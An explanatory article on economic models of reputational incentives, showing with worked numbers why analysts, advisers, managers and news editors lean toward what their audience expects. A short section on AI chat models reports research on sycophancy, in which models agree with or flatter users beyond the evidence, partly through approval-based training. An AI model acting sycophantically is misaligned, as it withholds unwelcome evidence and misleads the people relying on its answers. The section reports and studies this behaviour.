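# Reputational incentives that lead experts to tell principals what they expect

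## Experts, principals and reputations

People who sell advice need others to think them competent. An expert who wants to look well informed may tell clients what they already expect to hear, even when the expert's own evidence points the other way. Economists have studied the problem since the 1980s, mostly with mathematical models, and have applied those models to stock analysts, managers, consultants, company directors and politicians.

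Suppose an investor consults a stock analyst about a company. The investor already thinks the company will probably make a profit next year, but the analyst has found signs of a loss in its accounts. In twelve months the company will publish its results, and the investor will compare them with the analyst's forecast before deciding whether to pay for the analyst's work again. The analyst owns no shares in the company and gains nothing if the investor buys or stays away, so only the analyst's reputation is at risk. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) starts from a case much like this one.

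### The terms, with numbers

The analyst is the expert, someone with private information whose advice another person wants. The investor is the principal, who asks for the advice and acts on it. The evaluator is whoever judges the expert's competence. Here the investor is both principal and evaluator, but the evaluator could also be a rival firm considering hiring the analyst.

The analyst's finding in the accounts is a signal, which is private evidence about the question that may be mistaken. Suppose the analyst's signals are right 70% of the time, whether a profit or a loss is coming, and that before any report both people put the chance of a profit at 80%. That 80% is the prior. The posterior is the probability after taking new evidence into account, and Bayes' rule is the formula for calculating it from the prior.

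It is easiest to see with a hundred companies like this one. Eighty will make a profit, and the analyst will wrongly see a loss coming in 30% of those, which is 24. Twenty will make a loss, and the analyst will correctly see it coming in 70% of those, which is 14. So the analyst gets a loss signal 38 times, and in 24 of the 38 the company makes a profit anyway:

$$P(\text{profit} \mid \text{loss signal}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.24}{0.38} \approx 0.63$$

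The bad news lowers the chance of a profit from 80% to 63%. A profit is still more likely than a loss, so an analyst with evidence of a loss can sincerely believe that the investor is probably right.

The evidence still matters to the investor. Suppose the shares will gain $30,000 if the company makes a profit and lose $70,000 if it doesn't. If the chance of a profit is 80%, buying the shares earns $10,000 on average. At 63%, it loses about $6,800 on average, and the investor should not buy. An analyst who withholds the bad news therefore costs the client money on average, even though the forecast of a profit is more likely than not to be correct.

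Reputation is the evaluator's current belief about how accurate the expert's signals are. The evaluator also updates this belief by Bayes' rule. Suppose half of all analysts are good, with signals that are right 90% of the time, and the other half have signals that are right only 50% of the time. Nobody, including the analyst, knows which kind this analyst is (Ottaviani and Sørensen make the same assumption in their basic model). The average accuracy is then the 70% used above. If the analyst passes on the signal and it proves right, the probability that the analyst is good rises from 50% to 0.45/0.70, or about 64%. If it proves wrong, the probability falls to 0.05/0.30, or about 17%.

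Those last two figures depend on the investor's taking the report at face value. An evaluator sees the expert's report but not the signal behind it, and has to guess how the expert decides what to report after seeing the signal. If the investor suspects that this analyst forecasts a profit whatever the accounts look like, a correct forecast of a profit does nothing for the analyst's reputation. Much of the theory is therefore about finding reporting habits that are still in the expert's interest once the evaluator has guessed them correctly. Economists call this combination of habit and correct guess an equilibrium.

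### Advisers who want something from the decision

An older and more familiar reason to distrust advice is that the adviser may gain from what the listener decides. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gave the standard model of this problem, which is also the standard model of cheap talk, the economists' term for messages a sender can send without giving anything up. A 2025 lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare works through a simple version.

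A president has to choose a level of military spending, $y$. The president knows only that the right level, $t$, is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. An adviser knows $t$. The president wants spending to match $t$ and has the loss $(y-t)^2$. The adviser always wants a little more and has the loss $(y-t-\beta)^2$, where $\beta$ is the adviser's bias. Both the president and the adviser know $\beta$.

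Complete honesty cannot last here. If the president believed whatever number the adviser named, the adviser would name $t+\beta$ and get exactly the spending the adviser wanted. The president can work this out and stops believing the numbers. Vaguer statements can survive, though. Let the adviser say only "low" or "high", meaning below or above some cut-off $t_1$. On hearing "low" the president picks the middle of the lower range, $t_1/2$, and on hearing "high" the middle of the upper range, $(t_1+1)/2$. For the adviser to use the two words as agreed, an adviser who sees a $t$ exactly at the cut-off must be indifferent between them, which requires $t_1+\beta$ to lie halfway between the president's two choices. That gives

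$$t_1 = \tfrac{1}{2} - 2\beta$$

With a bias of 0.1 the cut-off is 0.3, and the president spends 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". Because "high" now covers 70% of the range, an adviser who says it when $t$ is only 0.2 gets far more spending than even a biased adviser wants, so the adviser reports honestly. Once $\beta$ reaches a quarter, no cut-off works and the adviser cannot credibly tell the president anything. Crawford and Sobel proved that, in general, the sender reports only which interval the truth lies in, and that under their further assumptions the receiver does better as the two parties' preferences come closer together.

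The stock analyst has no conflict of interest $\beta$ of the kind Crawford and Sobel assume. Removing that conflict lets their adviser tell the truth, but the reputational problem arises without it. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022) compare when each kind of adviser can be honest. A partisan adviser can be honest when the two sides want the same decision, while an adviser who cares only about looking informed can be honest when people are unsure enough about the answer beforehand. The evaluator in the reputational problem also observes the truth later, unlike Crawford and Sobel's president. A rule that barred analysts from owning the shares they write about would solve the partisan problem but not the reputational one.

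### Career concerns

The analyst cares about reputation because future work and pay depend on it. Economists call this motive career concerns, and the usual starting point is Bengt Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999), which first appeared in 1982.

Holmström considers a manager whose talent nobody knows, including the manager. What the manager produces in a year is the sum of talent, effort and luck, and employers see only the total. They pay next year's wage according to what they then expect the manager to produce. No contract rewards effort, yet the manager works, because a good year makes employers think better of the manager's talent. If they revise their estimate by half of any surprise, one extra unit of output this year adds half a unit to next year's wage. Employers understand perfectly well what is going on and subtract the effort they expect, so the manager does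 not fool them. But a manager who slacked would look untalented. As the record grows longer, each new year moves the estimate less and the incentive fades. (Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, repaired some mathematical errors in this part of the essay and found that the results stay qualitatively the same.)

Career concerns can motivate people to work even without an incentive contract. Later in the essay, Holmström considers managers who differ in how precise their information about an investment is, which Ottaviani and Sørensen credit as the first model of a reputation for being well informed. In this model, the firm cares about the investment's financial return, while the manager cares about how the investment will affect other people's estimate of the manager's talent. Holmström notes that the two may be only weakly related, and concludes that career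 motives can help or harm depending on how well they align with the firm's interests.

A forecaster's interests might seem to match the client's almost perfectly, since the market rewards accuracy and the client wants it. Meloso and colleagues quote the economists Michael Keane and David Runkle, who argued in 1998 that because analysts' livelihoods depend on accurate forecasts, the numbers they publish can safely be treated as what they really expect. The rewards are real. Analysts who do well in the "All-Star" ranking of the magazine *Institutional Investor* get larger bonuses than unranked ones, and Alan Greenspan and Laurence Meyer both ran successful forecasting firms before they joined the board of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

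The argument has a gap, because an analyst's best forecast may not reveal the analyst's evidence. With the numbers above, an analyst who gets a loss signal and wants the best chance of being right should forecast a profit, since even then a profit has a 63% chance. An analyst with a profit signal should also forecast a profit, so the investor learns nothing from the forecast.

Asking the analyst for a probability doesn't obviously help. An honest analyst would say about 90% after a profit signal and 63% after a loss signal, so anyone who knows the analyst's methods can infer the signal from the number. If the analyst says 63% and the company then makes a profit, the evaluator will conclude that the signal was wrong. An analyst who receives a loss signal and worries about this has a reason to say 90% instead. Ottaviani and Sørensen call it a "naive intuition" that experts who wish to seem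 accurate will report truthfully. They prove that when signals can take a continuous range of values, experts will not be completely honest except in very special cases.

### Three ways to judge an expert

How a wish to look competent bends advice, and how far, depends on what the evaluator compares the advice with.

The investor in the example waits for the company's results and checks the forecast against them. Economists who study forecasting mostly have this arrangement in mind. It gives the expert some reason to be honest, because a report that matches the outcome suggests good information. But the expert also has a reason to report whatever answer seemed likely from the start. Meloso and colleagues describe these as competing incentives, and which is stronger depends on how heavily the prior favored one answer.

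The evaluator often never learns the outcome, or learns it too late to matter. If a consultant advises against a merger and the board drops it, nobody will ever know how the merged company would have done. The evaluator can then judge the report only by whether it sounds like something a well-informed person would say. Well-informed people are usually right, so their reports match the answer that already seemed likely more often than guessers' reports do. When the outcome is unobserved, it no longer gives experts a reason to be honest, and an expert whom the evaluator trusts to report truthfully does best by always giving the likely answer.

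A supervisor may also have looked into the question personally and judge a subordinate's report by how well it matches what they found. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, analyses firms that rely on this kind of subjective evaluation and shows that it gives workers a reason to conform to the supervisor's opinion. The firm compares the worker's findings with the supervisor's to check that the worker has made an effort, not to encourage flattery. The worker is trying to match one particular person's opinion, which may differ from what people in general expect.

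In real jobs, principals judge experts both by outcomes and by their own views. A company's results will eventually show whether an analyst's forecast was right, but the head of research reads the forecast months earlier and already has an opinion.

### AI models and approval

AI chat models raise a similar worry. Developers train them partly on human approval, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the answers they rate highly. Researchers disagree about how much this training contributes to sycophancy, which is agreeing with, praising or validating a user beyond what the evidence warrants. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that the training can increase sycophancy when raters favour answers that agree with the user. Yang,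 Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed three openly documented models through training and found that most of the sycophancy was present before the approval stage. Just before that stage, the models scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy tests as they did just after it.

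## Leaning toward the expected answer when outcomes are checked

Ottaviani and Sørensen study how honest an analyst will be when the investor later checks the forecast against the company's results. In their model, the analyst can make any forecast without a direct penalty but cannot prove that it is right. The investor always learns the results, whatever the analyst said. The analyst doesn't know them when making the forecast, and so can't be sure what the investor will conclude from it.

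### When honesty pays

The simplest version has two possible answers and two possible signals. Ability is a number $t$ between 0 and 1, and an expert's signals are right with probability $(1+t)/2$, which ranges from half the time at ability 0 to always at ability 1. In the stock analyst example, the good analysts (right 90% of the time) have ability 0.8 and the guessers have ability 0. The average ability, $E$, is 0.4, which gives the 70% accuracy used before.

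If the investor takes reports at face value, the analyst's reputation rises to 64% after a correct report and falls to 17% after a wrong one, whichever answer the report named. So the analyst should name the answer that is more likely to prove right. Honesty therefore works only if each signal makes the answer it points to the likelier one. Write $q$ for the prior probability of a profit. After a loss signal, a loss is at least as likely as a profit when

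$$(1-q)\,\frac{1+E}{2} \;\ge\; q\,\frac{1-E}{2}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q \le \frac{1+E}{2}$$

The same calculation for a profit signal gives the lower limit, so honesty can be an equilibrium only if

$$\frac{1-E}{2} \;\le\; q \;\le\; \frac{1+E}{2}$$

With $E = 0.4$, the band runs from 0.3 to 0.7. Its upper limit equals the accuracy of the analyst's signals, because an expert can safely contradict the general opinion only when their evidence is at least as reliable as that opinion. If analysts were right 90% of the time on average, the band would run from 0.1 to 0.9.

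The example's prior of 80% lies outside the band. After a loss signal a profit is still 63% likely, so an analyst who forecasts a profit can expect a reputation of about 47% once the results are out:

$$0.63 \times 0.64 + 0.37 \times 0.17 \approx 0.47$$

An analyst who admits to the loss signal can expect to be rated only 34% likely to be good. Both figures are below the 50% the analyst started with, because a loss signal is evidence that the analyst is a guesser. Out of a hundred companies like this one, a good analyst would get a loss signal for 26 and a guesser for 50.

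An investor who understands this learns nothing from a forecast of a profit. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that outside the band, the expert's forecast conveys no information in any equilibrium.

Inside the band, honesty is possible but not guaranteed. If the investor ignores the analyst, the analyst has no reason to report carefully, so the investor is right to ignore the analyst. There is also an equilibrium in which the analyst is partly honest. At a prior of 60%, an analyst with a loss signal could report it two thirds of the time and forecast a profit otherwise. If the investor knew this, the analyst would have no reason to change.

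### What the client loses

An investor who gains $25,000 after a profit and loses $75,000 after a loss should buy a company's shares only if the chance of a profit is above 75%. Over a hundred companies, each with an 80% prior chance of a profit, an investor who hears "profit" every time and always buys earns $500,000, or $5,000 per company.

An honest analyst would report a profit signal for 62 of the hundred companies, and 56 of those would make a profit. Buying shares in only those 62 earns $950,000, or $9,500 per company. The analyst's concern for reputation therefore costs this client $4,500 per company, the full value of the analyst's evidence. Yet a client who only counted correct forecasts would prefer the useless analyst who always forecasts a profit, because that analyst is right 80 times in a hundred and the honest one is right 70 times.

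If the possible gain and the possible loss were the same size, the investor should buy whenever a profit was more likely than not. Outside the band, no single signal changes which answer is more likely, so this investor would lose nothing if the analyst withheld one. Withholding signals harms clients with lopsided stakes, because they need to hear about a danger even when it probably won't happen.

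Future clients also lose, because good analysts and guessers who all make the same forecast build up identical records. Analysts who value reputation in proportion to the chance that they are good don't gain from this, because they do equally well on average in every equilibrium, including the honest one where it exists.

### Shading the evidence

Honesty looks easier than it is in a model with only two signals. An analyst there can lie only by reporting the opposite of what they saw, and well inside the band that would lower their expected reputation. Real evidence comes in degrees, so an expert can shade a report slightly toward the expected answer.

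Suppose an economist is forecasting next year's growth and everyone expects 2%. The economist's private reading of the data points to 6% and deserves the same weight as the general expectation, so the economist's best estimate is 4%. The client believes that the economist passes on the raw reading, and will later judge the economist by how close that reading was to actual growth. The economist does best to claim a reading of 4%, since that is the most likely growth rate. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2002) derive this rule for normally distributed signals, under some extra assumptions, in *Professional Advice*, the working paper behind their two 2006 articles on the subject. A client who takes the 4% for a raw reading will average it with the expected 2% and plan for 3%.

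No fixed correction by the client can undo the shading. If the client doubled the report's distance from 2%, the economist, who still wants the client to infer a reading of 4%, would report 3%.

Experts lean toward the expected number because extreme reports look like noise. Poor economists' readings stray further from the truth than good ones' do, so a reading far from what everyone expects is more likely to come from a poor economist, though it may come from one who noticed something everyone else missed. *Why do experts give simple advice?* (2022) describes the bias as a hedge against making a report that the outcome contradicts.

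Complete honesty is so rare with graded evidence because it requires that the expert never benefit from a small change to the report, in either direction, whatever the expert has seen. Even when this condition holds, an arbitrarily small change in the prior or in the expert's attitude to reputation can break it. Ottaviani and Sørensen give two exceptions. In the first, nobody has any prior opinion on the question, so there is no expected answer to lean toward. In the second, the expert's evidence is either exactly right or pure noise, so any number other than the one the expert saw is certain to be wrong.

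The economist has an incentive to lean toward 2%, and a naive client gets reports that do. A client who understands the incentive isn't misled on average, but the economist can no longer convey the reading in detail. In the growth example, there is always an equilibrium in which the economist says only whether the reading was above or below 2%.

### Direction without intensity

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Professional advice*, find an even tighter limit for one kind of graded evidence. A signal $s$ lies between −1 and 1. Its sign is the direction in which the evidence points, its size is the strength, and a signal of 0 means nothing. The evaluator hears a message and infers an average strength $m$ for the signals behind it. When the two answers are equally likely beforehand, the formula for the expert's expected gain in reputation simplifies, apart from a constant factor, to

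$$\frac{m\,(s-m)}{1-E^2m^2}$$

If the evaluator infers the true strength ($m = s$), the expert gains nothing on average. An expert with evidence of strength 0.8 does best if the evaluator thinks its strength is about 0.4.

Suppose experts could use both "probably up" and "almost certainly up". An expert on the border between the two phrases must be indifferent between them. But this expert's evidence is stronger than the average behind "probably up" and weaker than the average behind "almost certainly up", so $s-m$ is positive for the milder phrase and negative for the stronger one, and the expert isn't indifferent. The same contradiction arises wherever the border is drawn, so the stronger phrase drops out of use. At most one message for each direction can survive, and Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that this limit of two also holds when the prior is uneven.

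Even when both messages are informative, they leave out much of what the expert knows. If average ability is 0.5 and the odds are even beforehand, an expert who sees favourable evidence may put the probability of "up" anywhere from 50% to 75%, but a client who hears "up" can conclude only that it is 62.5%.

With two possible answers and an average ability of 0.5, even two-message advice in this model is informative only if the prior lies between about 0.493 and 0.507. In the two-signal model with the same average ability, the range is 0.25 to 0.75. Part of the gap arises because graded signals are weaker on average and point the right way only 62.5% of the time, but the range for two-signal experts with that accuracy would still be 0.375 to 0.625.

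The extra fragility comes from experts with weak evidence. If the prior tips slightly toward "up", experts with faint evidence for "down" start saying "up". Only experts with stronger evidence still say "down", which makes it a more extreme claim. This deters the weakest of these experts, and so on until nobody says "down". Experts in these models have a strong tendency to lean toward the expected answer, but there are exceptions. In the informative equilibria that remain, at a prior of 50.5%, experts say "up" only if their evidence for it is stronger than about 0.33, so some who think "up" is likelier say "down".

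The limit of two messages depends on the kind of evidence. Ottaviani and Sørensen get three messages in a variant where extreme signals are more common among uninformed experts. The very narrow band is also a special case, because in the growth example "above" and "below" work for any expected growth rate. The loss of detail is more general than either of these results.

The lean toward the expected answer also persists under some changes to the expert's motives. In the 2002 paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen consider an expert who cares about the accuracy of the client's decision as well as about reputation. The expert still won't be fully honest if reputation has any weight at all, though they conjecture that experts who care more about accuracy can convey finer detail. Caring about one's standing relative to rivals makes no difference if the experts' errors are independent and their pay isn't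 simply a prize for the best-rated one. However, *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) describes a setting in which comparing two advisers restores truthful reporting.

### Experts who know how good they are

So far we have assumed that the analyst knows no more about their own ability than the investor does, which is hard to believe once the analyst has spent some years in the job.

If the prior probability of a profit is again 80% and analysts know whether they are good or guessing, a good analyst who gets a loss signal now thinks a loss is 69% likely and is willing to forecast one. A guesser thinks a profit is 80% likely whatever the signal. If everyone named the likelier answer, only good analysts would forecast a loss, so forecasting a loss would prove that an analyst was good. Guessers would then want to forecast losses too.

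The best equilibrium that Ottaviani and Sørensen describe is a compromise. Good analysts report their signals honestly, and guessers sometimes gamble on forecasting a loss. With these numbers guessers do so about 19% of the time, and the investor's belief that the analyst is good moves from 50% to the following:

| Forecast | Company makes a profit | Company makes a loss |
|---|---|---|
| "Profit" | 53% | 11% |
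| "Loss" | 35% | 83% |

An analyst who wrongly forecasts a loss keeps a reputation of 35%, while one who wrongly forecasts a profit falls to 11%. The investor judges the wrong forecast of a loss less harshly because making an unpopular forecast takes some confidence. The investor also gets useful advice again. A forecast of a loss lowers the chance of a profit to about 51%, and the client who needs a 75% chance earns about $10,300 per company. That is more than the $9,500 from honest analysts who don't know their own ability, because the guessers mostly don't report their worthless signals.

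Experts' knowledge of their own ability can push their reports away from the general opinion or toward it, though in these examples it always lets them convey some information. Analysts can't just announce how good they are, since they would all claim to be excellent. In the growth example, if clients expect to hear an economist's best estimate rather than the raw reading, the economist has a reason to exaggerate, because better economists reach more extreme estimates. But when an able expert with strong evidence has to use the same phrase as weaker colleagues, the client hears something closer to the general opinion than the able expert believes.

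The guessers in the table never say that they don't know. Backus and Little find that experts have difficulty admitting this even when someone can check their predictions. Smirnov and Starkov (2026) study analysts who know their own competence and can wait before making a prediction. They find that earlier predictions are more credible. Any prediction hurts the analyst's reputation in the short run, and later predictions hurt it more, while staying silent slowly improves it.

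### Advice that decides whether anyone finds out

The company will publish its results whether or not the investor buys the shares. A patient who turns down an operation never learns how it would have gone. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, analyse an expert who chooses between recommending something safe, which leaves the expert's reputation where it was, and something risky, which will visibly succeed or fail if the client goes ahead. The expert recommends the risky option only if its chance of success is at least

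$$\frac{\text{reputation lost by a failure}}{\text{reputation gained by a success}+\text{reputation lost by a failure}}$$

Suppose, as in the first example, that a success would raise the expert's reputation from 50% to 64% and a failure would cut it to 17%. The threshold is then 0.33/0.47, or about 70%. A patient with as much to gain as to lose would want the operation if its chance of success were above 50%.

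Lukyanov and Vlasova also find that the threshold rises with the expert's standing, so senior experts recommend risks less often than junior ones and succeed more often when they do. The result assumes that failures become more damaging, relative to the benefit of successes, as reputation grows. They give counterexamples in which the pattern reverses.

### Long careers

Klein and Mylovanov (2017), in *Will truth out?*, show that making many forecasts over a career can eliminate an expert's incentive to lean toward the expected answer. The expert must be patient, the career must be long enough given that patience, and competent experts must forecast well enough given that patience and career length.

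An extreme case suggests why. Suppose competent analysts never err, the rest guess, and investors drop anyone they know to be incompetent. An analyst who isn't sure which kind they are gets a signal of a loss when the prior probability of a profit is 80%. If the analyst is competent, the loss is certain, and forecasting a profit would end what could have been a long career. A guesser who forecasts a profit will probably be right this year, but this only delays discovery, since an analyst who forecasts a profit every year has about an 11% chance of getting through ten years without a mistake. A long career is realistic only if the signal is right, so the analyst might as well report it.

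In an earlier version, *Should the Flatterers be Avoided?*, Klein and Mylovanov (2011) find that when careers are too short for this, the best arrangement includes a grace period in which the expert privately learns something about their own quality.

The argument weakens once competent experts can be wrong. If good analysts are right 90% of the time and the prior probability of a profit is 95%, even an analyst who is certain of being good should still think a profit 68% likely after a loss signal. The expected answer is then the safer forecast for good analysts too, however many years they have ahead of them. Another early version, *Little White Lies* (Mylovanov and Klein, 2011), reports that the problem gets worse if competent experts occasionally make mistakes, and that it does not vanish as careers get longer. This is compatible with the 2017 result, in which the required quality of experts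 depends on career length, so lengthening careers without improving the experts need not make them honest. Even good stock analysts and economic forecasters make mistakes, so for them a long career at best partly solves the problem.

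## Confirming the audience when the truth stays hidden

The stock analyst's clients eventually see the company's results, but people who follow the news often can't check what they are told. When American troops fought a battle in the Iraqi city of Samarra in December 2003, few readers could find out which news outlet had reported it correctly. Fox News said that the troops had killed at least 54 Iraqis in one of the deadliest firefights since the fall of Saddam Hussein. The *New York Times* put the number at up to 54 and added that Iraqis disputed it. Al Jazeera's English website said that the commanders had no proof and that the only corpses at the local hospital were those of civilians.

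*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) opens with these three reports. It shows that news outlets can slant stories toward what their audiences already believe, even if owners care only about profit and audiences only about the truth.

### Why agreement looks like accuracy

If a newspaper announces that scientists have achieved cold fusion, most readers will reasonably think less of the newspaper. Poorly informed newspapers contradict the truth more often than well-informed ones, so readers who are fairly sure of the truth should expect poorly informed newspapers to contradict what they believe more often.

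Suppose the readers of a local paper think there is a 70% chance that a new tax is costing the town jobs. An excellent paper always finds the right answer and prints it. Reporters at an ordinary paper get the right answer 80% of the time. Over a hundred stories like this one, an excellent paper would report the expected answer 70 times. An ordinary paper with an honest editor would report it only 62 times, in 56 of the 70 cases where it was true and 6 of the 30 where it was false.

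If half of all papers are excellent and readers never learn the truth, a report that the tax is costing jobs should raise the probability that the paper is excellent from 50% to 70/132, or about 53%. The opposite report should lower it to 30/68, or about 44%. Readers in this example have no desire to see their own opinions confirmed.

### Editors whom nobody can check

Editors in this model know whether their own paper is excellent or ordinary. If readers trusted an ordinary editor to be honest, that editor would do best to print the expected answer every time. But if every ordinary editor did that, the unexpected answer would become proof of excellence, and ordinary editors would all want to print it. A forecast of a loss could become proof of excellence in the same way among analysts who knew their own ability.

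The two temptations balance only if readers learn nothing about quality from either report, which requires ordinary papers to give the expected answer exactly as often as excellent ones do. Write $\theta$ for the readers' prior, $\pi$ for the accuracy of an ordinary paper's reporters, and $\sigma$ for the probability that an ordinary editor who gets an unexpected finding prints the expected answer instead. The condition is

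$$\underbrace{\theta\pi+(1-\theta)(1-\pi)}_{\text{expected findings}}+\sigma\,\underbrace{[\theta(1-\pi)+(1-\theta)\pi]}_{\text{unexpected findings}}=\theta$$

and solving it gives

$$\sigma=\frac{(2\theta-1)(1-\pi)}{\theta(1-\pi)+(1-\theta)\pi}=\frac{0.4\times0.2}{0.14+0.24}\approx 21\%$$

In the hundred stories, the ordinary paper's reporters come back with the unexpected answer 38 times. The editor reverses 8 of those, so the paper reports the expected answer 70 times instead of 62. The editor would misreport only 9% of unexpected findings if the prior were 60%, and 12% if reporters were right 90% of the time. The share of excellent papers makes no difference, because even a few give ordinary editors something to imitate.

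Advice is more informative here than it was from the analyst with an 80% prior, whose forecasts gave the client no information. This is partly because the reporters' accuracy exceeds the prior, and partly because Gentzkow and Shapiro assume that excellent papers always print the truth, so an unexpected report can always earn a paper some credit. When readers never learn the truth, worse equilibria also exist, including one in which ordinary editors ignore their reporters and print the expected answer at random 70% of the time. But the 21% solution is the most informative, and even a tiny chance that readers will find out the truth leaves only one equilibrium, which is close to that solution.

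The ordinary editor gains nothing from this distortion, because both kinds of paper now print the expected answer 70% of the time and readers' opinion of the paper stays at 50% whatever it prints. The distortion also makes the news less accurate. A reader who acts on an honest ordinary paper is right 80% of the time, compared with 70% without a paper. After the distortion, the reader is right about 78% of the time, so the improvement over having no paper shrinks by 21%.

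Gentzkow and Shapiro prove that if excellent newspapers are rare and feedback is weak, a rule forcing ordinary editors to be honest would leave readers no worse off and the papers better off. Readers would pay more for more accurate news, and an ordinary paper's reputation would fall very little because readers hardly expected it to be excellent. An ordinary editor can't get the same benefit by promising to be honest, because readers never see what the reporters found.

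In *Media Bias in the Marketplace*, Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone (2014) trace the idea to Prendergast's work on employees and to Brandenburger and Polak's (1996) paper on financial markets, *When Managers Cover Their Posteriors*. In that paper, managers care about their company's current share price, so they make the choices the stock market favours rather than those their own better information supports.

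With the same numbers, shareholders think there is a 70% chance that the company should launch product A rather than product B, and the manager's evidence is right 80% of the time. If shareholders trust the manager to follow the evidence, they will put the chance of success at 90% when the manager launches A and 63% when the manager launches B. The share price reacts to the announcement, before there are any sales figures. A manager with evidence for B therefore gets a higher price by launching A, which has only a 37% chance of being right. This can happen even if shareholders don't doubt the manager's competence, and it leaves the company with the less promising product and a misleading announcement.

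### When some readers find out

Suppose readers have some chance, $\mu$, of learning the truth before they judge the paper. An unexpected finding still has a 63% chance of being correct, so if readers do learn the truth, the editor should have printed it. A paper that turns out to be wrong must be ordinary, while one that turns out to be right is excellent with probability 1/1.8, or about 56%. If readers expect honesty, printing the finding therefore beats suppressing it by

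$$(0.63-0.37)\times0.56\approx0.146$$

If readers don't learn the truth, suppressing the finding wins by the gap between 53% and 44%, or 0.089. Honesty is worthwhile when

$$0.146\,\mu\;\ge\;0.089\,(1-\mu),\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \mu\ge 0.38$$

Below that point the bias returns gradually. When readers have a 20% chance of learning the truth, the ordinary editor misreports about 11% of unexpected findings. At a 10% chance, the editor misreports about 17%. These figures assume that the editor shares the readers' prior and values reputation in proportion to the probability of being excellent. Gentzkow and Shapiro prove that, under their assumptions, such a threshold always exists and is below 100%, so feedback can keep editors honest even if readers don't always learn the truth.

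"Media Bias and Reputation" predicts that slant will be worst in reporting on foreign wars, tax policy and climate science, where outcomes are hard to observe or arrive long after the story.

### Rival outlets as a source of feedback

Readers may learn the truth from a competitor. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's version, one outlet has a scoop, the others then discover the truth and publish follow-ups, and each reader may see one. The editors who follow up also care about their reputations, and since they know the truth, they gain nothing by printing something false. With more outlets, a reader is more likely to see a follow-up, which has the same effect as raising $\mu$. If the town's readers would find out about the tax on their own only 10% of the time, a one-in-three chance of seeing a rival's follow-up would raise their chance of learning the truth to 40%, enough to make the first editor honest.

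Extra outlets do not reduce bias if one owner controls them all and readers judge them together. A follow-up that contradicted the original story would show that the whole group was ordinary, so its editors always confirm the story. Gentzkow and Shapiro offer this as an argument for limits on media mergers.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that competitors know the truth for certain. If they had only another uncertain finding, they too would be tempted to lean toward the readers' opinion. They might also want to damage the first outlet, a motive that helps if they can prove its mistakes but hurts if they can simply invent some.

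A divided audience can also keep an editor honest. If half the readers expect one answer and half expect the other, any report that pleases one half will displease the other, so the editor gains nothing by slanting. But readers who can choose between two outlets may sort themselves by opinion, and then each editor has a like-minded audience to please. Both outcomes are equilibria in the model when feedback is weak, so we can't tell from the theory alone which one a divided country will get.

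### Weather, football and television time

Weather forecasters get feedback within a day. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite studies by Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler, who found that when American forecasters gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained about 20% of the time. If a forecaster had evidence of snow in New Mexico in July, predicting it would surprise everyone, but the next day's weather would show whether the prediction was right.

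People also plan their day around the forecast and may want accuracy for that reason alone. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore turned to sport, where feedback is just as quick, people have strong feelings and little usually depends on the prediction. They compared the *New York Times* sports editors' picks for American football games from 1994 to 2000 with the betting odds. The editors picked the New York Giants somewhat more often than the average team, and the New York Jets somewhat less often. Six experts at the *Boston Globe* favoured the local Patriots more than the average team between 1983 and 1994, but they favoured some other teams even more. This is some evidence against the idea that newspapers flatter local fans, though it covers only three teams, and neither comparison includes similar predictions that nobody could check.

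To study the effect of competition, they used recordings of local television news from the 30 days before the 2000 presidential election, covering 74 stations in 58 cities and their surrounding areas. They measured how long George W. Bush and Al Gore spoke on each station, and scored the station's imbalance as the square of the difference between Bush's share of that time and one half. A station that split the time 58 to 42 would score about 0.006, and one that split it equally would score zero. Each additional station with local news in an area was associated with a score about 0.006 lower, roughly a third of a standard deviation. The association held after they adjusted for region, population and income.

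This is a weak test of the theory. The score measures equal time rather than accuracy, and it ignores whether a station favoured the candidate its own viewers preferred, which is the kind of slant the model describes. Areas with many stations may also differ in ways the adjustments missed.

One of Gentzkow and Shapiro's anecdotes shows more directly how a rival can change an editor's mind. The CBS programme *60 Minutes* had photographs of the torture at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq but held them for two weeks after the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff asked the network not to show them. CBS broadcast them when it learned that Seymour Hersh was also working on the story for the *New Yorker*. As Gentzkow and Shapiro point out, the pressure to stay quiet came from the government, so the case supports their argument about competition but not the one about readers.

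### Perhaps people just like to agree

There is a simpler explanation for all this, which is that people enjoy reading that they are right. Mullainathan and Shleifer (2004), in *The Market for News*, build a model on that assumption. A newspaper has data $d$ and prints $d+s$, where $s$ is the slant. Its readers believe $b$. They dislike slant as such, with weight $\chi$, and dislike news that conflicts with their belief, with weight $\phi$. A paper that wants to please them minimises

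$$\chi s^2+\phi\,(d+s-b)^2,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad s=\frac{\phi}{\chi+\phi}\,(b-d)$$

Suppose readers believe the economy is growing at 3% and the data show 1%. If they dislike slant three times as much as they dislike contradiction, the newspaper moves a quarter of the way from the data toward their belief and gives the impression of 1.5%. It can do this without printing a false number. Mullainathan and Shleifer illustrate this with two imaginary stories about a rise in unemployment from 6.1% to 6.3%. One has a headline about growing fears of recession, the other announces a turnaround, and each includes its own eminent economist or strategist.

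Much of the evidence fits both theories. In a 2002 survey by the Pew Research Center, nearly 30% of Americans who called themselves conservative said they could believe all or most of what Fox News said, compared with less than 15% of liberals. The pattern was reversed for National Public Radio. In a well-known 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed people studies of whether the death penalty deters crime, and the participants rated the studies that supported their own view as better done. Psychologists often cite this as evidence of a taste for confirmation. Gentzkow and Shapiro reply that people without this taste would also rate studies they agreed with more highly if they reasoned by Bayes' rule.

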